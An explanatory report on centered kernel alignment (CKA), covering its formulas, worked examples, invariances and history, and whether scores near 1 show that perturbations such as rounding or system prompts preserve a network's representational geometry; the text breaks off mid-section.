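# Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and what it shows when neural network activations are perturbed

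## How CKA compares two sets of activations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two sets of neural network activations arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Activations are the numbers that a layer's units produce when the network processes an input, such as a sentence or an image. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to neural network research as a way to compare separately trained networks. Researchers have since also used it to check whether a disturbance has altered what happens inside a single network.

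In that second use, the same inputs pass through the same network twice under different conditions, such as coarser numerical rounding or an extra instruction in the input, to test whether the network's internal representation of the inputs has changed. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three language models on the same texts while varying the numerical precision and the batch size (how many texts the hardware processes at once). At the last token of the prompt, CKA was at least 0.995 in every non-trivial comparison. Khatri took this to mean that the global geometry, the overall pattern of similarities among the inputs, was preserved. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared 17 models with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's message). They counted a layer as modified when its CKA fell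 below 0.95. Researchers disagree about how much a value near 1 shows, and most of the disagreement stems from how the score is calculated.

### From activations to a Gram matrix

The activations of one layer form a matrix, X, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of p units. The second run yields another activation matrix, Y, for the same n inputs in the same order.

The first step is to centre each matrix by subtracting each column's mean from that column, so that the average activation is zero. If each row is a point in p-dimensional space, centring shifts all the points together so that their mean is at the origin. From here on, X and Y stand for the centred matrices.

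The next step is to take the inner product of every row with every other row (multiplying the two rows unit by unit and adding the results). The product is large and positive for two inputs that lie in the same direction from the average, negative for inputs on opposite sides of it, and zero for inputs whose directions are at right angles. The n-by-n table of these products is the Gram matrix, $XX^{\top}$. Its size does not depend on the number of units. Verma, in *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail*, calls this the key step because it allows comparisons between layers of different widths. The two sets of activations must still come from the same number of inputs.

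### The formula, written three ways

Linear CKA treats each Gram matrix as one long vector of n² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of two matrices and adding up the products. The Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is the ordinary length of those entries written out as one long vector.

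The same number also comes out of a calculation on units, with no Gram matrix in sight:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Here $Y^{\top}X$ holds the inner product of every column of Y with every column of X. Up to a constant factor these are the covariances between the units of one run and the units of the other. The two numerators agree because

$$\langle XX^{\top},YY^{\top}\rangle=\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})=\mathrm{tr}(Y^{\top}XX^{\top}Y)=\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2 .$$

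The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The middle step only moves the last factor of the product to the front, which does not change the trace. The denominators agree for the same reason. Summing agreement over all pairs of inputs therefore gives the same total as summing squared covariances over all pairs of units, so a programmer can use whichever table is smaller.

The second form also shows that CKA lies between 0 and 1. It cannot be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares, and it cannot exceed 1 because it is a cosine. CKA is 0 only when every unit in one run is uncorrelated with every unit in the other. Josse and Holmes (2013) point out in *Tests of independence and Beyond* that if each run has a single unit, CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. For example, a correlation of 0.9 gives a CKA of 0.81.

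Kornblith and colleagues reached the formula by a third route, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Gretton and colleagues had proposed HSIC in 2005 as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. For two uncentred Gram matrices K and L its usual estimate is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad H=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

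where I is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and multiplying by H does the centring. HSIC depends on the scale of the activations, since doubling every number in one run makes it four times as large. CKA is the version that divides the scale out. With $h_{KL}$ as shorthand for the HSIC of K with L, and $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ for the HSIC of each matrix with itself, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\,h_{LL}}}$$

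The factors of (n−1)² cancel, and if K and L contain ordinary inner products, the result is linear CKA again. The HSIC form is useful because K and L can instead contain another measure of similarity between inputs.

### Four inputs, worked through

Suppose a layer has two units and the network processes four inputs, with activations (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). Both columns already average zero, so centring changes nothing. The first input's inner product with itself is 4·4 + 1·1 = 17, with the second input 16 − 1 = 15, with the third −15 and with the fourth −17. The full Gram matrix is

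$$XX^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}17&15&-15&-17\\15&17&-17&-15\\-15&-17&17&15\\-17&-15&15&17\end{pmatrix}$$

The first and second inputs lie close together, as do the third and fourth, but the two pairs are far apart, because the first unit varies much more than the second.

Now double the second unit's activations. The stretched copy, Y, has rows (4, 2), (4, −2), (−4, 2) and (−4, −2), and its Gram matrix is

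$$YY^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}20&12&-12&-20\\12&20&-20&-12\\-12&-20&20&12\\-20&-12&12&20\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiply matching entries and add. Each row contributes 17·20 + 15·12 + 15·12 + 17·20 = 1,040, so the numerator is 4,160. The squared entries of the first matrix sum to 4,112 and those of the second to 4,352. Dividing everything by 16 leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{4160}{\sqrt{4112\times4352}}=\frac{260}{\sqrt{257\times272}}\approx0.983$$

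which is an angle of about 10 degrees.

The calculation on units is shorter. The two columns are at right angles, so all three matrix products are zero off the diagonal. The diagonal entries are 64 and 4 for $X^{\top}X$, 64 and 16 for $Y^{\top}Y$, and 64 and 8 for $Y^{\top}X$. The numerator is 64² + 8² = 4,160, as before.

The activations for each of the four inputs moved by a distance of 1, so the change has a Frobenius norm of 2. The original matrix has a norm of √68, or about 8.25. The change was therefore about 24 percent of the original norm, but CKA fell by less than 2 percent.

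Kornblith and colleagues give one more way to write the score, which uses the eigenvectors of the two Gram matrices. These are the independent patterns across inputs that make up each matrix, and the eigenvalue of each pattern measures how much variance it carries. Write $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}$, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for those of $YY^{\top}$. Then

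$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

In the example, both matrices have the same two patterns. One contrasts the first pair of inputs with the second pair, and the other contrasts odd inputs with even inputs. The eigenvalues are 64 and 4 before the stretch and 64 and 16 after it, so the numerator is again 64·64 + 4·16 = 4,160, of which the first pattern contributes 4,096.

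### Changes that leave CKA at exactly 1

Some changes to the activations, however large, do not affect the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, states that any transformation that leaves the table of similarities between inputs unchanged also leaves the score unchanged. For linear CKA, each case can be proved in a line or two of algebra.

CKA does not change when the activations are rotated, reflected, rescaled or shifted. Rotating or reflecting the activation space multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q, so $QQ^{\top}=I$ and the Gram matrix stays the same, $XQ(XQ)^{\top}=XQQ^{\top}X^{\top}=XX^{\top}$. Reordering the units is a special case. Multiplying every activation by the same nonzero number a multiplies the Gram matrix by a², which scales the vector of its entries without changing its direction, so the cosine is unchanged. Adding the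 same vector to every row of X shifts each column and its mean by the same amount, so centring removes the shift.

A general linear map, which may stretch some directions more than others, turns X into XA and the Gram matrix into $XAA^{\top}X^{\top}$. Unless $AA^{\top}$ acts on the data as a plain rescaling, the entries change in different proportions and the angle opens up. Doubling the second unit was a map of this kind. The four inputs give these values:

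| Change to the four inputs | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| Quarter turn: (a, b) becomes (−b, a) | 1 |
| Second unit changes sign | 1 |
| Both units multiplied by 3 | 1 |
| 10 added to the first unit for every input | 1 |
| Second unit multiplied by 2 | 0.983 |
| Second unit multiplied by 4 | 0.750 |
| Second unit multiplied by 8 | 0.303 |

Conversely, CKA equals 1 only when one centred Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other, because a cosine equals 1 only when two vectors point the same way. The two centred sets of activations can then differ only by rotation, reflection and overall scale. Kornblith and colleagues wanted these invariances because they were comparing networks whose units have no common order or orientation. A classifier with fixed weights lacks these invariances, so a rotation that leaves CKA at 1 can change its predictions.

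Without centring, adding 10 to the first unit for every input would lower the score from 1 to 0.138, even though no input has moved relative to any other. A large constant shared by both runs would instead push the uncentred score towards 1, because it would dominate both Gram matrices regardless of how the activations for individual inputs changed.

### Other kernels

A kernel is any function that serves as the inner product in the Gram matrix, and the usual alternative to the linear one is the radial basis function (RBF) or Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. It equals 1 for two identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, and a small σ gives more weight to differences among close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set σ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that overall scale doesn't affect the score,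 as it would with a fixed σ. In the four-input example the median distance is 8 both before and after the stretch. RBF CKA is 0.980 with σ at 0.8 of the median and 0.936 at 0.4, compared with 0.983 for linear CKA, because the stretch mainly affects the two short distances. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) gives the general rule that Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA as σ grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/σ². Kornblith and colleagues saw little difference between the kernels in most of their experiments. When they used the score to match corresponding layers across ten separately trained image networks, the linear kernel and the RBF kernel at 0.8 were both right 99.3 percent of the time, but the RBF kernel at 0.2 was right only 80.6 percent of the time.

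Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined code from five research groups and needed 12 labels to distinguish their versions of CKA. The versions differed in the kernel, in how they estimated HSIC, and in whether they reported the cosine or the angle. They could give very different scores on the same pair of datasets, and no simple conversion linked one version to another. The name "CKA" alone therefore doesn't specify how a score was computed. Below, "CKA" means linear CKA with the standard HSIC estimate unless stated otherwise.

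### Where the measure comes from

Linear CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient, as Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge. Josse and Holmes credit the statistician Yves Escoufier with introducing the RV coefficient in the early 1970s as a correlation between two whole tables of data. Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, presented it as a measure of similarity between two configurations of the same n individuals, and showed that principal component analysis, regression and several other classical methods amount to maximising it under different constraints. Food scientists have used it to study, for instance, whether wines that taste alike are also chemically similar.

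Machine learning researchers reached nearly the same formula while working on a different problem. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues sought a way to tell whether a kernel suits a classification task before training. They took the cosine between the kernel's Gram matrix and an ideal one built from the correct labels, without centring either matrix, and called it alignment.

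Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, argued that centring is critical. Their counterexample puts every negative case at one point and every positive case at another, so that a straight line separates the classes perfectly. The centred score for a simple kernel is 1 whatever the proportion of negative cases, but the uncentred score varies with that proportion and is about 0.71 when the classes are the same size. On a real dataset of DNA splice sites, the correlation between a kernel's alignment and its accuracy was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without, so the uncentred score tended to favour the worse kernels.

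Neuroscientists had meanwhile developed representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008. The method describes a brain region or a computational model by a table of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli, and then compares tables (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). The comparison traditionally uses a rank correlation, whereas CKA uses a cosine, but the two approaches are closely related. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), a centred form of the analysis is equivalent to CKA. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues applied this earlier work to neural networks. They compared the existing approaches, chose the normalised HSIC as their index, and tested it on network layers.

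### What a row is, and why the rows must match

The CKA formula does not fix what a row represents. In Khatri's study, each row is one text, represented by its activations at one layer and one token position, and each CKA value covers a whole set of texts. Usama and Chang use one row per token, compute a separate CKA for each user query, and average the results over 100 queries. Kornblith and colleagues pooled 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences into one matrix for their tests on translation models.

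These choices measure different things. Suppose a system prompt added the same vector to every token's activation within a query, but a different vector for each query. Each per-query CKA would be exactly 1, because centring removes the constant vector. A CKA with one row per query could be much lower, because the queries would have moved relative to one another.

In image networks, each row is usually an image, and each column is one channel at one location in the image. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that when a layer is flattened this way, shuffling the locations in the same way for every image only reorders the columns, so the score stays the same even though the spatial layout is scrambled.

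Whatever the rows represent, each row must correspond to the same item in both matrices. If the four inputs from the earlier example are compared with an exact copy whose second and third rows are swapped, CKA is 512/4,112, or about 0.125, even though both matrices contain the same four points. Reordering both matrices in the same way does not change CKA. Khatri therefore keeps the same row order across all runs. A system prompt adds tokens to one run that have no counterpart in the other, so only the query's tokens can serve as rows.

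The columns of the two matrices do not have to correspond, which makes CKA attractive for comparing two networks. As Williams and colleagues explain, the networks share inputs, but there is no direct correspondence between one network's neurons and the other's. In a perturbation study, unit 300 before the perturbation is still unit 300 after it, so one can also subtract one matrix from the other and measure the difference, as Khatri does alongside CKA. The CKA score does not use this correspondence between units.

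Rows are harder to match once a language model starts generating text. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so if a rounding difference changes one token, the two runs continue from different text. When Khatri changed only the batch size in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the two runs had different tokens in 25 percent of rows by the twentieth generated token. Matching rows still began with the same prompt, but in those 25 percent the network was processing different text, so CKA computed at that position mixes the effect of the rounding with the effect of the new words.

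## The case for reading a value near 1 as preserved global geometry

When the rows of the two matrices match, the plainest reading of a CKA near 1, and the one Khatri adopted, is that the inputs still have nearly the same arrangement relative to one another. A careful defender of this reading applies it only to the arrangement as a whole, up to rotation and overall scale. Individual activations may have moved, and a few pairs of inputs may have moved closer together or further apart. The defence rests partly on an argument by Kornblith and colleagues about which changes a similarity score should ignore, and partly on algebra that shows how much rearrangement a given score allows.

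### Why rotations drop out and stretches do not

A similarity score could stay the same under more changes than CKA does. If a layer's activations go through an invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions and squeeze others, and the next layer's weights go through the inverse map, the network still computes the same function. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity score should therefore stay the same under every such map. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in the two representations whose activations correlate most strongly, has this property.

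Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that a similarity score unchanged by all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and the inputs' activations are linearly independent. Under those conditions, an invertible linear map can turn any set of activations into any other, so the score must be the same for all of them. For example, in a study with 1,000 texts and a layer of 4,096 units, such a score would not detect a perturbation that left the activations linearly independent.

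Kornblith and colleagues also objected that training is sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes progress first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so the scale of a direction affects what a network learns. Scale is also consistent between networks. They plotted the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, along the two directions in which a layer's activations vary most. The plots looked similar for networks with different random starting weights. Distances between inputs depend mainly on these directions. These distances also have practical uses, for example in style transfer, which redraws one picture in the manner of another.

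By contrast, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training paths if the starting weights favour no direction. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score to be unchanged by overall rescaling as well, but not by rescaling each unit separately. Any invertible matrix is a rotation followed by a stretch along the axes and another rotation, so a score unchanged by both rotations and separate rescalings would be unchanged by any invertible linear map, and the practical objection would apply again.

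This argument is about separately trained networks, not a single network whose later layers keep their weights. It still supports the narrower claim about geometry, because rotation and uniform rescaling preserve the ratios between distances.

### Matching layers across networks

To test the idea, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. Random guessing would be correct about one time in ten.

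| Similarity score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC, which is CKA without the normalisation | 22.2% |
| CCA and two of its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

The same test separated the scores much less clearly on transformers, the architecture used in today's language models. Every score did better than chance, and CKA with a Gaussian kernel and one form of CCA did best. The test therefore showed a large advantage for linear CKA only on the image networks.

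In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues made networks deeper by repeating their layers. With eight repeats, more than half of the layers had a high CKA with the last one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. High CKA between layers thus coincided with no further improvement on the task.

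These results helped establish CKA. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes it as one of the most commonly used in the literature. But a matching test only checks that the correct layer scores higher than the others, so a score of 0.6 can pass as well as 0.99. The meaning of a particular value, such as 0.995, has to come from the formula.

### How much rearrangement 0.995 allows

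Write K for the centred Gram matrix before the perturbation and L for the one after it. A CKA of 0.995 puts them at an angle of 5.7 degrees. To turn this into an error, multiply K by whatever number c brings it closest to L, and measure what remains:

$$\min_c \frac{\|L-cK\|_F^2}{\|L\|_F^2}=1-\mathrm{CKA}^2$$

At a CKA of 0.995 the remainder is 1 percent of the squared norm of L, or 10 percent of its norm.

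| CKA | Angle | Remainder, share of norm | Remainder, share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 31% | 9.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 14% | 2.0% |
| 0.995 | 5.7° | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.9999 | 0.8° | 1.4% | 0.02% |

The remainder is an error in the geometry because a centred Gram matrix determines every distance between inputs, as *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) points out. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

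$$d_{ij}^2=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

K can also be recovered from the table of squared distances by subtracting the row and column means, adding back the overall mean, and multiplying by −½. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes a relative of CKA that skips the normalisation and measures the distance between the two Gram matrices. This distance is proportional to the distance between the two tables of squared distances after their means are removed in the same way.

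A CKA of 0.995 therefore limits how much the two geometries can differ in total. That total is summed over all n² entries of the Gram matrix, so a few entries can still differ greatly. For example, swapping the activations of two unrelated inputs out of 1,000 changes two rows and two columns of the matrix, or about 4 entries in every 1,000, and lowers CKA only to about 0.996. With 100 inputs, the same swap would lower it to about 0.96.

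Centering also hides a change that affects all pairs equally. If every squared distance between two different inputs grows by the same amount, the Gram matrix changes almost entirely on its diagonal, which holds only n of its n² entries. A small remainder therefore means a small average error in the Gram matrix's entries, which is not quite the same as a small average error in the distances.

Even with these qualifications, the agreement has consequences for what one can read out of the activations. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA measures the average alignment between the best linear readouts from two representations, over a whole distribution of decoding tasks. A short calculation shows why. Give each input a random target value, collect the targets in a vector z, and weight each unit by its covariance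 with the target. These are, up to scale, the weights that regression chooses under a heavy penalty on large weights. The readout's outputs are $XX^{\top}z$ before the perturbation and $YY^{\top}z$ after it. Averaged over independent random targets with mean zero and variance one, the inner product of these two output vectors is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(XX^{\top}z)^{\top}(YY^{\top}z)\big]=\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})$$

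which is the numerator of CKA. The same average for each representation with itself supplies the denominator.

So at a CKA of 0.995, readouts fitted separately before and after the perturbation would, on average, give closely matching outputs across a broad range of tasks. The match can be much worse on a particular task, and this result doesn't cover a readout fitted before the perturbation and then left unchanged. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats the readout interpretation of CKA as established, and adds that such measures were never meant to show that two systems use the same internal mechanism.

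### Why small changes barely lower the score

Call the perturbation E, so that Y = X + E, with all three matrices centred. Its relative size is $e=\|E\|_F/\|X\|_F$. With $A=X^{\top}X$ and $C=E^{\top}X$, the numerator of CKA is

$$\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2=\|A+C\|_F^2=\|A\|_F^2+2\langle A,C\rangle+\|C\|_F^2$$

and the denominator is

$$\|A\|_F\,\|A+C+C^{\top}+E^{\top}E\|_F=\|A\|_F^2+2\langle A,C\rangle+\text{terms of order }\|E\|_F^2$$

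The first-order term, $2\langle A,C\rangle$, is the same in both and cancels in the ratio. It also has to cancel because CKA equals 1 when E is zero and can never exceed 1, and with a first-order term, either E or −E would push it above 1. For small perturbations, 1 − CKA therefore grows with the square of the perturbation, so halving the perturbation cuts 1 − CKA to about a quarter. In the four-input example, doubling the second unit gave a CKA of 0.983. Multiplying that unit by 1.5 instead halves the change and shrinks 1 − CKA from 0.0166 to 0.0030. The factor is 5.6 because higher-order terms still matter for a change this large, and it approaches 4 as the stretch gets smaller.

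Usama and Chang state the result as a bound, their Proposition 1:

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\le\frac{2\|E\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F}+O\!\left(\frac{\|E\|_F^3}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F^{3/2}}\right)$$

The bound is easier to interpret in terms of e and the participation ratio, which is the effective number of directions that carry variance. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the participation ratio is

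$$r=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{\|X\|_F^4}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F^2}$$

It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 20 if 20 directions share it equally. The four-input example has two directions, but one of them has 16 times the variance of the other, so r is only 1.12. Substituting r into the leading term of the proposition gives

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\lesssim 2e^2\sqrt{r}$$

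For a perturbation of 1 percent and a participation ratio of 20, the right-hand side is 0.0009, so CKA is at least about 0.999. For the doubled unit in the four-input example, the leading term is 0.125, more than seven times the actual loss of 0.0166.

Usama and Chang's proof sketch needs one correction. It bounds $E^{\top}X$ by the product of the Frobenius norms of E and X, which leads only to 2e²r, or a CKA of 0.996 in the same case. Replacing the Frobenius norm of X with its largest singular value, the most that X can stretch a unit vector, gives the bound they state.

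Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, approach the question through the Gram matrices. Their method uses CKA on attention patterns to detect whether one language model derives from another, and they wanted to know how far the score can fall when a derived model changes those patterns slightly. If the Gram matrix changes by at most a fraction ε of its norm, with ε below 1, they prove that

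$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\le 2\varepsilon^2$$

The bound from Zhang and colleagues is about four times looser than necessary. L lies inside a ball of radius ε‖K‖ around K, so its angle with K is largest when the line from the origin to L is tangent to the ball, where the sine of the angle is ε. CKA is the cosine of this angle, so the most it can fall below 1 is exactly $1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$, or about ε²/2 for small ε. A change of just under 10 percent in the Gram matrix therefore guarantees a CKA of at least 0.995, whereas the bound from Zhang and colleagues requires the change to stay below 5 percent.

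Their bound becomes looser still for someone who knows only the change in the activations. The inequality they use for this step gives ε ≤ e(2 + e)√r. With e = 0.01 and r = 20, ε could be as large as 0.09, and the guaranteed CKA is 0.984. The largest singular value of X again helps, because with it

$$\varepsilon\le 2e\,r^{1/4}+e^2\sqrt{r}$$

and ε is at most 0.043. Combined with the exact limit, this guarantees a CKA of 0.9991 with no neglected terms. It also reproduces the leading term of Usama and Chang's bound, since half the square of $2e\,r^{1/4}$ is $2e^2\sqrt{r}$. Solving for e shows that when r is 20, no perturbation smaller than about 2.3 percent can bring CKA below 0.995.

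The norms in these formulas are those of the centred activations. If a constant vector shared by all inputs accounts for 99 percent of the squared norm of the raw activations, the centred norm is a tenth of the raw norm. A perturbation of 1 percent relative to the raw norm can then be 10 percent relative to the centred norm, which lowers the guarantee for r = 20 from 0.999 to about 0.88.

The bounds offer reassurance that a tiny disturbance has not scrambled a representation, but they also make measuring CKA less informative. If the centred perturbation is known to be 1 percent and r is near 20, the bounds already imply a CKA above 0.999, so computing it adds no evidence.

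### Large changes that barely lower it either

The bounds hold even for the perturbation of a given size that lowers the CKA score most. Noise spread evenly across all units lowers it far less. The estimate below was calculated for this report using only the definitions above, and has not been published.

Let every entry of E be independent noise with mean zero and the same variance, across n inputs and d units. Let $T=\|X\|_F^2$, so the squared norm of the noise is about e²T. On average, and for large n and d,

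$$\|E^{\top}X\|_F^2\approx\frac{e^2T^2}{n},\qquad \langle X^{\top}X,E^{\top}E\rangle\approx\frac{e^2T^2}{d},\qquad \|E^{\top}E\|_F^2\approx e^4T^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1d\right)$$

The terms that are linear in E average out to nearly nothing. Dividing by $\|X^{\top}X\|_F^2=T^2/r$ gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1+e^2r/n}{\sqrt{1+2e^2r/n+2e^2r/d+e^4r\,(1/n+1/d)}}$$

If the added terms are small, the two contributions of e²r/n cancel and

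$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\approx e^2\,\frac{r}{d}+\frac{e^4r}{2}\left(\frac1n+\frac1d\right)$$

The unsimplified formula can be checked against the case where each run has one unit, because CKA must then equal the squared correlation between the two runs. As n grows without limit, the formula becomes $1/\sqrt{1+(2e^2+e^4)\,r/d}$. With one unit, r and d are both 1 and this reduces to 1/(1 + e²), which is the squared correlation between a variable and a copy of it with independent noise added.

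If the noise is half as large as the centred activations (e = 0.5), with r = 20, d = 4,096 and n = 3,000, the first term is 0.00122 and the second is 0.00036. CKA is then about 0.998, so the noise lowers it by less than 0.2 percent. The drop is this small mainly because of the factor r/d. The noise spreads over 4,096 directions, but the activations vary mainly in about 20 of them, so only about half a percent of the noise's squared norm falls where the activations vary.

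A defender of the geometric reading can reply that this high score is correct. In so many dimensions, the noise vectors are nearly at right angles to one another and to the differences between inputs. The noise therefore increases every squared distance by about 25 percent of the mean squared distance, and this increase typically varies by less than 2 percent of that mean. The larger of two distances stays larger unless the two were nearly equal. The global geometry can fairly be described as preserved, even though all the distances have changed.

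The direction of a perturbation affects CKA as much as its size does. The table is based on 3,000 inputs, with the variance of their activations split equally among 20 directions. Every perturbation is half as large as the centred activations.

| Perturbation with e = 0.5 | CKA |
|---|---|
| Multiplying all activations by 1.5 | 1 |
| Independent noise spread evenly over 4,096 units | 0.998 |
| Independent noise spread evenly over the 20 directions | 0.80 |
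| Independent noise along one of the 20 directions | 0.60 |

### Why a high score does not bound the change

The bounds show that a small perturbation keeps CKA high, but the converse is false. Reversing the sign of every activation changes the activations by twice their own size and leaves CKA at 1. Multiplying every activation by ten gives e = 9 and also leaves CKA at 1. Usama and Chang acknowledge that equal CKA values do not imply equal activations, but they still take their proposition as support for using CKA as a proxy for perturbation size. An upper limit on 1 − CKA cannot justify that use on its own. In their system-prompt data, larger perturbations do go with lower scores, but this is an observation about system prompts and doesn't follow from the inequality.

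Procrustes analysis rotates and rescales one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a high linear CKA implies a high similarity after such a fit. The implication is loose in the noise example, however. With many more inputs than units, CKA would be 0.999, yet the best rotation and rescaling would leave 20 percent of the squared norm of the perturbed activations unexplained. Harvey and Lipshutz show that a small Procrustes distance always guarantees similar linear readouts, but similar readouts guarantee a small Procrustes distance only when the participation ratio is low.

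A low score does not show that information was lost, either. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two representations can support the same function while their linear CKA is arbitrarily close to zero, because unequal scaling of features lowers the score. In the four-input example, dividing the second unit by 8 would undo the stretch that lowered CKA to 0.303.

### Reading and comparing scores close to 1

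Small differences between CKA scores near 1 can hide large relative differences in how much the geometry has changed. When CKA drops from 0.999 to 0.995, 1 − CKA grows from 0.001 to 0.005, and the angle whose cosine is CKA grows from 2.6 to 5.7 degrees. For small perturbations in a fixed direction, the angle grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, and 1 − CKA grows with the square of that size. Either measure is easier to compare across conditions than CKA itself.

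Williams and colleagues proposed the angle arccos(CKA) because, unlike 1 − CKA, it satisfies the axioms of a distance, including the triangle inequality, so the angle between two representations is at most the sum of their angles to any third. Suppose changing the number format gives a CKA of 0.995, and then changing the batch size gives 0.995 relative to the previous run. The angle between the first and last runs could be as large as 11.5 degrees, which corresponds to a CKA of 0.980. Ten such steps could in principle add up to 57 degrees, or a CKA of 0.54.

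Measuring very small values of 1 − CKA also requires enough numerical precision. For evenly spread noise with e = 0.01, r = 20 and d = 4,096, the estimate above puts 1 − CKA at about 0.0000005. Standard 32-bit numbers just below 1 are spaced about 0.00000006 apart, so rounding errors in the calculation could exceed that difference. Computing the score in 64-bit arithmetic avoids the problem.

The value 0.995 is the lowest that Khatri happened to observe, not a standard cut-off. Translating it into 5.7 degrees or a 10 percent remainder does not make it a boundary between preserved and altered geometry. When Usama and Chang raised their own cut-off from 0.90 to 0.99, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the share of layers counted as modified in the most affected model rose from 55 percent to 82 percent. A universal cut-off would also have to work for all the versions of CKA that Cloos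 and colleagues catalogued. Even within one version, the damage that a score of 0.995 allows depends on the number of inputs, the number of units and the participation ratio, and having few inputs relative to units can inflate the score by itself.

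## The case that CKA mostly reflects the directions of largest variance

CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so when a few directions carry most of the variance, they can almost entirely determine the score. How much damage is compatible with a given score therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the variance is. Critics of the geometric reading conclude that a value near 1 may show only that the perturbation preserved the directions of largest variance.

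### How squared variance sets the weights

The weighting follows from the eigenvalue form of CKA. Each term in the numerator multiplies an eigenvalue from before the perturbation by one from after it. Each eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along one direction, so a direction that the perturbation does not change contributes in proportion to the square of its variance. A direction with a quarter of the leading direction's standard deviation has a sixteenth of the variance and 1/256 of the weight.

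The four-input example has exactly these proportions. Now replace the second unit's values, 1, −1, 1, −1, with 1, −1, −1, 1. Its variance stays the same, but the new values are uncorrelated with the old ones. A classifier that reads the sign of the second unit still gives its old answer for the first two inputs and gives the opposite answer for the other two. It is now right half the time, which is chance. Fitting a new linear regression to the changed activations does not help either, because neither unit correlates with the old feature any more. CKA, however, is

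$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{64^2}{64^2+4^2}=\frac{256}{257}\approx0.996$$

Doubling the second unit gave a CKA of 0.983 but changed no signs, so every answer stayed the same. CKA was therefore lower for the harmless change than for the harmful one, and a researcher using a cut-off of 0.99 would flag only the harmless one.

Two short formulas extend the example to any number of directions. Let q be the share of the total squared variance that the affected directions hold:

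$$q=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{affected}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

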